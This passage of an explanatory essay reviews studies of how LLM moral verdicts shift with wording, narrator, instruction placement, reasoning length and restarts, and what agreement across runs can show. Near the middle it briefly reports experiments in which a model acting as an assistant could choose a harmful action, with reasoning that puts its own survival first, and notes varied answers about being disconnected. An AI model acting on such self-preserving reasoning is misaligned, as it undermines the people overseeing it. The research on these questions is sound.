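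The two experiments also differ in ways that would make the newer models look steadier even if they were not. The newer models could answer only yes or no, whereas the models judging Reddit posts chose among five verdicts. If van Nuenen and Sachdeva had counted only flips between blaming and clearing the narrator, their average flip rate across all the altered texts would have been about 7% instead of 12.4%. Many of the scenarios given to the newer models are textbook cases, including fifteen trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and the models were almost certainly trained on published discussions of them. The Reddit posts, by contrast, are long, specific and one-sided. The researcher who tested the newer models also used only paraphrases and changes of detail such as nationality or age. Most of the flips in the larger study came from changing the narrator or how the question was asked,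 which this researcher never did.

### Changing the narrator or adding a hint

Retelling the posts from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, about three times the rate for surface edits. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative.

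Their design doesn't isolate the effect of perspective, however, because each retold version came with its own instructions and labels. In the original prompt, they mentioned the subreddit and offered labels such as "You're the Asshole". For the retold versions, they asked for "a clear judgment" of an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "in the wrong" or "at fault".

One retelling kept the first person and mainly removed the Reddit language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts, while a third-person retelling about "the main person" flipped 27.3%. Most of the effect therefore appeared without any change of narrator. Taking the story off Reddit and renaming the verdicts may account for much of it, perhaps because "asshole" and "at fault" aren't quite the same accusation.

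The third-person version also made the models' explanations sound slightly more certain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" and subtracted hedging words such as "perhaps". The result rose by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one word in every 1,200, which few readers would notice.

Persuasive hints had a smaller effect, at 10.8%. These edits added a sentence in which, for example, the narrator admitted to a pattern of such behaviour or claimed that friends agreed. Some are weak evidence, so a changed verdict may be reasonable. Others backfired, as in the case of a narrator who had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models found no one at fault, but three blamed him when the experimenters replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

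### Changing how the verdict is asked for

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's usual prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5%. The verdicts from these two variants differed 28% of the time. The models blamed only one side in 67% of cases when they explained first, 71% when they gave the verdict first and 79% when the instructions were in the system message.

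These rates probably overstate the rates for an ordinary mix of posts. The sample contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, but the most stable verdict, "the other party is at fault", accounts for 56% of verdicts in the full collection. It changed in 40.5% of cases across all four ways of asking, including free text, while each of the other three changed in about 80%. Weighting these figures by the mix in the full collection lowers the overall rate from 71% to about 58%. If the effects of changing order and placement shrink in the same proportion, those changes would alter about 18% to 23% of ordinary verdicts, still well above the noise floor.

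The averages also hide large differences between models. Moving the instructions changed 11% of Claude's verdicts, though with 100 posts the true rate could be from 6% to 19%. Claude's noise floor was 6.2%, so the move may have had no effect.

The 55% for free-text advice is the least reliable figure in the table. On 59 answers that two people also sorted, the model that coded the advice matched one of them 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%. It put 40% of the answers under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the people. It agreed well with people on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90. By that measure, the free-text advice was much kinder to narrators than the answers to the structured prompt. Of 875 answers that switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, 775 cleared a narrator whom the model giving the advice had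 blamed under the structured prompt. Someone who asks only for advice may therefore never hear a criticism that the model would make if asked for a label.

Himmelreich's trolley experiment shows how much a model's answer can depend on the phrasing of the question. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model from OpenAI was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning it more often favoured saving the greater number. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich tried four wordings, with 100 runs of each, on four models that OpenAI has since replaced. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

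| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Case described in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4o's 14% was low mainly because it often refused or gave no clear answer. It answered "no" to pulling the lever in only 17% of those runs. Himmelreich thinks the advisory wording "Should I" triggers safety refusals. But GPT-4o answered "yes" every time to the version that described the case in full, which changed only the opening and kept the advisory question. The advisory wording therefore cannot be the whole cause, and the lack of a description seems to have mattered too.

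In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. GPT-4o-mini approved in 92% of runs when asked whether pushing was permissible, but in 7% or fewer when asked "Should I push?" These answers can be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. The results for o3-mini are more puzzling. It answered "yes" in 2% of runs on the original wording and 71% when the prompt described the case. It refused to answer in 86% of runs on the original wording, so using only that wording would have revealed almost nothing about its verdict.

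### Judging one rule or fifty-seven

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models to judge whether the chatbot in each of 500 exchanges with users had broken any of 57 rules. They adapted the rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models and showed the judges either one rule at a time or all 57 together. They ran each request five times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results. The judges included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are newer than the models in the other experiments described here.

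Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw all 57 rules instead of one, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency. In one exchange that Liao and colleagues describe on the project's website, a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks about taking the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot tells the user to take over. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it had only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when it had all 57 rules it judged that the chatbot was encouraging safe behaviour.

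The researchers also counted how often a judge's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its separate verdicts. This rate rose from about 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of the rise comes from how they define a conflict. A "yes" on any one rule counts as a violation of the set, so if each separate check had a 2% chance of producing a stray "yes", 57 checks would produce at least one in 68% of exchanges. Comparing the same rule in the two conditions gives better evidence because it avoids this problem.

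Some of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be creative", so the percentages don't transfer directly to moral dilemmas. But all six judges also became more lenient on a rule against pursuing objectives other than those a model was given. Having the judges consider the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three models and increased them for two. Training one judge to be consistent worked better, although this only makes its verdicts agree with each other.

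### Spreading the question over a conversation

People often give a chatbot one consideration at a time. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, studied this with 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. A script played the user in 48,000 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The script gave the two reasons in one message or two, in either order, and then asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

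Reversing the order of the reasons flipped the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one flipped it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at temperature zero, so they could not subtract the rate at which recommendations flip when the same conversation is repeated.

Random noise can't explain the whole order effect, though, because the advice moved on average towards whichever reason came last. This shift was significant for all four models when the reasons came in separate messages and for none when they came together. In the two-message version, the later reason had more influence even though the model had already given advice based on the first reason alone, and that advice was still in its context.

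A user's stated opinion had less effect. When the scripted user began with "I think I should" or "I think I should not", GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. The shift reached 1.5 points in individual cases. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

Tennant and colleagues also checked whether the models responded to relevant information. A request to talk about the weather had no effect on the final advice, while a new and relevant fact moved it by up to 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas. Claude, which best resisted the user's opinion, was also the least responsive to new facts. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, a new fact in favour of acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average. A test that scored models only on stability would have missed this weak response to new facts.

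### Letting the model reason first

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared each model's majority verdict across three runs with reasoning off and three with it on. The verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Since verdicts varied between identical runs on up to 7% of scenarios, even the largest of these effects is hard to separate from noise with three samples.

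The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from six options such as utilitarian, deontological (based on duties) and virtue ethics. Reasoning changed this label on 9% to 19% of scenarios. According to the paper, this means reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But the label also varied between identical runs, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and a choice among six options can vary in more ways than a yes or no.

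Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, while Qwen's averaged 2,639. Claude's 1% is therefore weak evidence of how two pages of reasoning would affect its verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older models built to reason at length: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. On a sample of 1,200 texts, again balanced across verdicts, the overall flip rate was 19.4%, and individual models ranged from 17.2% to 22.9%. The ordinary models had similar rates when the order or placement of the instructions changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also contrast the 19.4% rate with the 12.4% average for altered texts, but that average comes from the full collection, where steady verdicts are more common. The results suggest that long reasoning did not eliminate the instability, but they do not show that it made the instability worse.

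They then searched 9,831 reasoning texts for signs that a model was checking itself, such as reconsidering its first leaning. Where models checked themselves under all three protocols, their verdicts agreed across protocols 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same dilemmas, so it is likelier that hard cases prompt both the checking and the changes of verdict than that checking causes the changes.

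### A reported contradiction rate of 78%

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report that models contradict themselves in up to 78% of comparisons, even within a single ethical school. That figure is based on very few answers. The experiment used four scenarios, with three prompts per scenario for each of three schools (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). Three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) answered each prompt once. The researchers then translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Gemini, and compared them in pairs.

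The 78% figure comes from seven pairs out of nine, for one scenario under one school. Over the whole experiment, the results by model and scenario add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or 18%. No prompt was run more than once, so it is unknown how many of the 19 are noise.

The scenario with the high rate concerns a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of a duty to tell the truth and ends with the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule ahead of protecting her from harm, and ends with the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent judge who favoured the lie would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

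The conflicts are also between logical translations, not verdicts. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, both of Llama's answers allow that a comforting lie may be justified. In one, the correctness of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers conclude that these statements "do not completely align", which is a much weaker finding than a contradiction. These small models may reason unevenly, as Nokhiz and colleagues claim, but the 78% does not estimate how often an AI reverses its moral verdict.

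### Clear cases and contested ones

The instability in these experiments is concentrated in particular dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted their results by the original verdict and found that, when the text was altered, "the other party is at fault" changed 8.9% of the time, "the narrator is at fault" 29.8%, "everyone is at fault" 50.6% and "no one is at fault" 54.0%. These percentages are doubtful because, given how common the first verdict is, they imply an overall rate of at least 18%, while the study reports 12.4%. The paper also gives a conflicting figure of 30.2% for "no one is at fault". The ranking is easier to believe, because "the other party is at fault" was also by far the most stable verdict in the protocol tests.

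With reasoning off, all five newer models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, such as the footbridge, harmless taboo violations, torture to find a ticking bomb and editing the genes of embryos. Agreement between the models on these 21 was no better than chance, but the researcher had selected them because the models disagreed, which guaranteed a low figure. Turning reasoning on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on the 21 from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but it also broke the consensus on four of the 79. The models may agree on a standard trolley case partly because the usual answer was in their training data.

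It is less certain how much of this holds for the strongest current models, because the detailed rates for narrator and protocol come from models from 2024 and early 2025. The best evidence that the problem persists in later models comes from Tennant and colleagues, who tested an older model alongside newer ones. The older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed its advice most often when the order of the reasons changed, in 22.3% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all from 2026, still did so in at least 13%. Newer models have since been released.

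Across the model generations tested, verdicts mostly stayed the same in clear cases but changed in contested ones, and they changed more when experimenters altered how they asked the question than when they reran the same prompt. The doctor's dilemma, which split twelve to eight, is a contested case. Another twenty runs of the same prompt would give a more precise estimate of that split, but asking for the reasons first or presenting the patient's side last could well produce a different majority.

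## How one line of reasoning becomes certain, and what restarting reveals

In the doctor's case, the twenty restarts split twelve to eight, yet all of them could have ended with a stated confidence as high as the first run's 97%. Each run's confidence is based only on its own text, which by the last paragraph may contain two pages of argument for one side. If the certainty comes from lock-in, restarts should be a good test, because each new run forms its early leaning independently.

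### The lock-in model

Prakul and Harshit Hiremath set out the idea formally in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. Their account has three steps:

1. The language model draws a leaning from the possible answers, with probabilities that depend on its training.
2. It writes its reasoning with the leaning already in its context, so tokens that fit the leaning are more likely than tokens that contradict it.
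3. It produces an answer and a confidence from the question and the finished reasoning.

In a real language model, the first few tokens set the leaning, rather than a separate draw. For example, one run on the doctor's case starts with "The sister could die" and another with "The patient was promised".

To argue that confidence rises, Hiremath and Hiremath track how much of the text supports the leaning:

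$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if token $i$ supports the leaning and 0 otherwise, so $C_t$ is the share of the first $t$ tokens that support it. They assume that the chance of a supporting token never falls as the text grows, and that a higher $C_t$ never lowers the stated confidence. They also assume that whether the answer is right depends only on the leaning, which later reasoning cannot change. They conclude that average confidence never falls as reasoning gets longer, while the chance of being right stays the same.

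Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, which rule out the possibility that reasoning uncovers a mistake and reverses the first leaning. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models do sometimes change course.

The argument also has a gap, because its assumptions can all hold while confidence falls. Suppose each token has a 70% chance of supporting the leaning, however long the text, and the model states high confidence only when more than 90% of the text supports it. After one token, the model would state high confidence in 70% of runs, because the only token supports the leaning. After a thousand tokens, the supporting share is close to 70% in nearly every run, so the model would almost never state high confidence. For confidence to climb as described, the text has to become more one-sided as it gets longer, and confidence has to follow that change fairly smoothly.

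Lock-in might therefore happen in a run, and experiments have to show whether it does. The paper cites a human parallel, psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 argument that people often reach a judgment by intuition and then construct reasons for it.

### What 47 trap questions showed

Hiremath and Hiremath tested the idea on 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, none of them moral. One question asks how many days a frog needs to climb a ten-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slides back two metres each night. The answer is eight, but ten is tempting. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, four instructions about how much to reason, and then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

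| Instruction | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap in points | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Write two or three sentences first (light) | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Write a step-by-step solution first (medium) | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check (heavy) | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

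Between direct answers and heavy reasoning, the model's confidence rose by three points and its accuracy by 28. Lock-in should instead raise confidence while accuracy stays level. The model was also most overconfident when it answered directly, without writing any reasoning that could have locked it in.

The last column shows calibration error. To compute it, the researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average can't be smaller than the overall gap, so an error of 0.044 next to a gap of 49.3 points means one of the two figures is wrong. Heavy reasoning was no worse than light reasoning on either measure. The published error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015, and the gap ended almost where it began. The paper defines calibration drift as an error that falls with some reasoning and rises with more,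 which is the reverse of what it reports.

The data are also limited, since only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence score for a trap question. An unsure model may write "moderately confident" instead of a number. Such replies were excluded, which would raise the average confidence of the rest.

One result that the paper presents as a sign of lock-in is more likely due to a bias that most runs share. Given that all A are B and all B are C, the model gave the wrong answer that all C are A with full confidence, both when it answered directly and after light reasoning. These were separate runs, so the error in one could not have caused the error in the other.

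Hiremath and Hiremath expect lock-in to matter less for subjective judgments and for tasks with many acceptable answers, partly because confidence is harder to compare with accuracy there. Early text can still shape later text when there is no agreed answer, as in moral dilemmas. On such dilemmas, Tennant and colleagues found that models shifted towards the later reason even after giving advice on the first. That is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, although the new reason came from the user and not from the model's own reasoning. Switching reasoning on seldom changed the verdicts of the five newer models that judged 100 moral scenarios. This could be because the reasoning merely defended the models' first leanings, or because those leanings were sound.

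### Leanings of 60/40 and 98/2

An invented example shows what restarts can reveal if lock-in does occur. Suppose a model's opening sentences on the doctor's case lean towards "disclose" in 60% of runs and towards "keep the secret" in 40%. Every run begins with a statement that the case is close and 55% confidence in the answer it leans towards. The reasoning then repeats the considerations for that answer without adding any new facts, and the run ends with the same answer at 95% confidence, never having switched to the other.

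A single run produces a page of argument and a verdict with 95% confidence. Restarting the model can produce the other verdict, also with 95% confidence. Five restarts have a 91% chance of including both verdicts.

If only one of the two verdicts is correct, at most 60% of the runs are right, whichever verdict it is. Their average confidence is 95%, so as a group they are overconfident by at least 35 percentage points, and by 55 if "keep the secret" is correct. An individual run may still have the better argument.

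If only the leanings change, to 98% and 2%, each run's confidence still rises from 55% to 95% without any new fact to justify it. But two thirds of the time, all twenty restarts will end in "disclose", and 94% of the time, at most one will end differently.

| | Leanings 60/40 | Leanings 98/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the end of every run | 95% | 95% |
| Runs that are right if "disclose" is correct | 60% | 98% |
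| Runs that are right if "keep the secret" is correct | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that twenty restarts all agree | about 1 in 27,000 | 67% |

Restarts can therefore detect certainty only when it depends on the path a run happened to take, so they miss certainty that every path produces, including certainty that comes from an error common to all runs. In the 98/2 case, the runs may be right nearly every time even though their confidence came from repetition.

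The final confidences also don't show whether confidence rose during a run. Twenty runs that all end at 95% could have started at 55% or at 95%. To find out, an experimenter has to stop copies of a run at several points and ask each copy for its confidence.

Restarting a run can reveal overconfidence that continuing it would miss. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes a rule called CABStop, which is meant to halt a run before it becomes overconfident. At regular intervals, a program compares the model's stated confidence with a separate estimate of its accuracy, and halts the run if the confidence exceeds the estimate by more than about ten points. In the simplest version, the model continues its current reasoning five times, and the estimate is the share of continuations that agree. Under lock-in, however, every continuation starts with the run's existing leaning. In the 60/40 example,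 all five would agree, the estimate would be 100%, and the program would let a run with 95% stated confidence continue. Restarts from the bare prompt would put the estimate at around 60%, so the program would halt the run. Hiremath and Hiremath have not tested the rule.

### Finding where a verdict becomes fixed

Restarting a model shows that its runs diverge, but doesn't show where in the reasoning this happens. Macar and colleagues locate the point by resampling from inside a run. They keep the reasoning through a given sentence and have the model write the rest many times, often 100. Repeating this at each sentence shows how the share of continuations reaching each final answer changes as the reasoning gets longer.

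Suppose that 60% of runs on the doctor's case open with "The sister could die", and 90% of the continuations from there end in "disclose". The other 40% open with "The patient was promised", and only 15% of their continuations end in "disclose". The overall share of "disclose" is still 60%, because the continuations are ordinary samples from the same model. By the variance formula used earlier for wordings, the difference between the two openings accounts for 0.135 of the total variance of 0.24, or 56%. Under pure lock-in, this percentage would reach 100% as soon as the leaning appeared. If it grew slowly over two pages, the later reasoning would determine much of the outcome.

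The method takes a lot of computation, since a run of fifty sentences needs 5,000 partial runs. A model also often brings back an idea after an experimenter removes it, so Macar and colleagues remove it each time it returns, count the removals and measure how the final decision changes once the idea no longer returns.

They tried this on simulated scenarios in which a model acting as an assistant could choose to do something harmful. Sentences that put the model's own survival first stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and the decision hardly changed without them. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. The model wasn't asked for a moral verdict in these scenarios, but the results suggest that the principle stated in a run may not be what determined the decision.

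Pasting an objection into a run can understate how much that objection would affect the verdict. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they had written or copied from other runs mostly had effects close to zero. When they instead sampled until the model produced a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the model stopped making the harmful choice altogether. If someone pasted "But the patient was promised secrecy" into a run that favours disclosure and nothing changed, the verdict might still change if the model raised the same objection in its own words.

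Another of their experiments traced how a misleading hint influenced a run. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. Macar and colleagues kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs giving that wrong answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this for every possible cutoff point in the reasoning.

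The more of the hinted reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had selected runs that ended in that answer. More informatively, the increase was usually gradual, whereas a leaning fixed at the start would have produced an early jump. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, also appeared 30% less often in hinted runs.

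If moral reasoning works the same way, a slanted phrase in the doctor's case could bias many small choices about what to mention and when to reconsider, even if no single step looked like a mistake to a reader. Only restarting with different wording would reveal the phrase's influence.

The résumé experiment is closer to a moral verdict because there is no answer key for whom to interview. For each version of a résumé, Macar and colleagues collected 500 runs, then had the model restart once from each sentence of every run and continue to the end. They grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified lowered it sharply, and remarks about strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too. An experimenter could use the same procedure on a moral dilemma to learn which considerations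 affect the verdict.

### Whether confidence grows with length

If lock-in were common, longer reasoning should usually go with higher confidence. Studies of this have found conflicting results, partly because they measured different kinds of confidence. None used moral dilemmas.

The result that best supports lock-in comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They removed the scientists' confidence ratings from 300 statements in international climate reports and asked models to restore them. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the statements 6% too high on average. With a budget of 384 tokens, or a few paragraphs, it rated them 21.3% too high. On a similar test about causes of cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, then fell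 to 35.7% at 768 tokens.

These ratings are the model's guesses about how sure the scientists were, not measures of its own confidence. It could have chosen "very high" while being unsure that this was the right rating. When Lacombe and colleagues let the model search the web, its accuracy reached 88.3%. The search may have found the original sentences with their ratings, but the result still shows how much more the model gained from new information than from longer reasoning.

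*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* found that confidence fell as reasoning grew longer on puzzles with many solutions. Models listed every valid timetable, or every set of numbers with a given sum, that they could find, and then rated their confidence. Some of the comparisons were between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, so differences in training could explain them. A better test interrupted a model's reasoning after different numbers of reflection steps. With more reflection, the model found more solutions and its confidence rating fell.

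The researchers attribute overconfidence to reasoning that settles too early on a few lines of thought, much as in lock-in. Their restarts show how narrow one run can be. A single run of Qwen3-8B found about 10% of the valid timetables on average, while 32 runs together found about 50%. How a model uses extra reasoning probably matters more than the length itself. The model has reason to become less sure if it looks for alternatives, but not if it keeps restating its case.

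*The Cost of Reasoning* separates length from repetition more directly, using questions about images. Longer reasoning again went with lower confidence. But the more often the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer, the more probable the answer's tokens became, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. The score was 0.50 without reasoning, 0.14 with reasoning, and 0.48 with reasoning when the answer was hidden. Hiding the same number of random tokens instead raised the score only to 0.21.

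However, users rarely see token probabilities, only a stated confidence such as the 97% in the doctor's case. When the researchers asked models whether their answers were correct, reasoning did not systematically inflate the models' confidence. But the formula for this check includes only the question, the image and the answer, not the reasoning. A model may behave differently when it states its confidence with two pages of its own argument in its context.

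Agreement across ten runs held up better than token probability. On mathematical questions, the score for agreement rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it. On identifying cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. For questions that call for reasoning, this is direct evidence that restarts provide information about reliability that the probability within one run does not.

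Stated confidence can also change when the reasoning stays the same. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed long extracts from Shakespeare before mathematics and science problems. Models reasoned for less time, mainly because they did less checking. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less text before reaching its first candidate answer and 36% less afterward.

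The researchers then took reasoning that the model had written without the extracts, removed the last 64 tokens and asked for a confidence rating. When only the problem came before the reasoning, 62.0% of the texts received the highest rating. When 16,000 tokens of irrelevant material came first, 90.4% did. The reasoning was identical in both cases, so this difference doesn't fit the lock-in model, in which confidence reflects how consistently the text supports its leaning.

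If a test puts the doctor's case to a model twenty times, each time at the end of the same long conversation about something else, the model might check its reasoning less and sound surer in every run than it would in an empty context. The twenty answers could agree and still overstate the model's confidence.

### Whether longer runs drift apart

If later reasoning only defended the first leaning, longer runs would agree with each other as much as shorter ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this on science, general-knowledge, coding and AI-safety questions. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, in most tests at least 30 times per question, and divided the error into two parts:

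$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. In the doctor's case, suppose that "keep the secret" is correct and the model leans 60/40 towards "disclose". The runs are then wrong 60% of the time, and the squared-error version of the formula splits this 0.60 into 0.36 from bias and 0.24 from variance. If the model leans 98/2, the error rises to 0.98, with 0.96 from bias and 0.02 from variance. Restarts measure the variance, but nobody can work out the bias without knowing the right answer.

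Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Hard questions could explain this, since they tend to need more reasoning and cause more mistakes, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in runs longer than the median for that question than in shorter runs, with about the same accuracy.

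This is evidence against a leaning that never moves, but it doesn't show that length causes the scatter, since a run that starts with no clear leaning may go on for longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Asking a model to think longer about the doctor's case might therefore make its verdicts a little steadier, even if the runs that happen to be longest are the least predictable.

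The experiments' open-ended questions on AI safety are the closest they come to moral questions. The more a model reasoned about one of them, the more its answers differed in meaning from run to run. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Hägele and colleagues didn't measure bias on this set because the questions have no fixed answer to measure it against.

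They also averaged the answers of several runs of o4-mini on science questions. The variance shrank in proportion to the number of runs, but the bias did not change. If the model leaned 98/2 toward "disclose" in the doctor's case, a thousand restarts would measure that preference very precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the doctor should tell the sister.

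## Why every run can agree and still be wrong

Restarting a model stops a mistake in one run from carrying over to another, but it can't correct a mistake in the model's weights or the question, which all the runs share. In the doctor's case, every run reads the same account of events, so none has the facts it leaves out. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 200 grams too high will still do so if someone weighs a parcel on it twenty times.

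### How much likelier agreement is if the verdict is right

Agreement supports a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agreement})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

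The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 4, even odds become four to one, or an 80% chance of being right. If it is 1, the odds don't change, however many runs agree.

### Twenty-one judges, or one model twenty-one times

The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives a mathematical basis for the hope that many opinions are better than one. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options, where each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and is not influenced by the other voters or any outside factor. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

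Twenty-one such judges, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority about 83% of the time, and 101 of them do so about 98% of the time. The margin of the vote also matters. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1-p$, then *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority with a margin of $d$ votes is right:

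$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}$$

This assumes that neither verdict was more likely to be right beforehand. If $p$ is 0.6, an 11–10 majority is right 60% of the time and a 15–6 majority 97% of the time. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right, but judges like these would reach one on only about 1 in 46,000 questions.

Now suppose one model answers each question twenty-one times. It leans towards the right verdict on 60% of questions and the wrong one on 40%, and on every question 95% of its runs give the verdict it leans towards. A single run is right 59% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05). The majority of twenty-one runs almost always gives the verdict the model leans towards, so it is right 60% of the time. The twenty extra runs add one percentage point of accuracy, and a thousand more would add practically nothing.

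This model's runs are unanimous on 34% of the questions where it leans toward the right answer, and on the same share of those where it leans toward the wrong one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a unanimous verdict is right 60% of the time, as often as any other majority verdict. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the effective number of runs, introduced earlier for repeated wordings, can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation between runs. The correlation here is about 0.80, so any number of runs is equivalent to at most 1.2 independent runs.

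The ratio is exactly 1 only because the model is as steady when it is wrong as when it is right. In the table, the model's steadiness is fixed at 95% when it leans toward the right answer and varies when it leans toward the wrong one.

| Runs that follow a wrong leaning | Chance that all 21 agree when the leaning is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
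| 80% | 0.9% | 37 | 98% |
| 90% | 11% | 3.1 | 82% |
| 95% | 34% | 1 | 60% |
| 99% | 81% | 0.4 | 39% |

In the last row, unanimity makes the verdict less likely to be correct. This could happen if a model's errors came mostly from a strong bias, such as siding with whoever tells the story, while its correct verdicts came from weighing reasons that were more closely balanced.

Finding out which row describes a real model requires questions with known answers. On the factual questions that Farquhar and colleagues used, wrong answers tended to vary more than right ones. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, however, agreement between runs was a poor guide to whether a model had identified a cat or dog breed correctly. So the ratio depends on the subject, and nobody can measure it directly on contested moral questions.

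### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports an experiment by three Google DeepMind researchers, who wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, in four steps:

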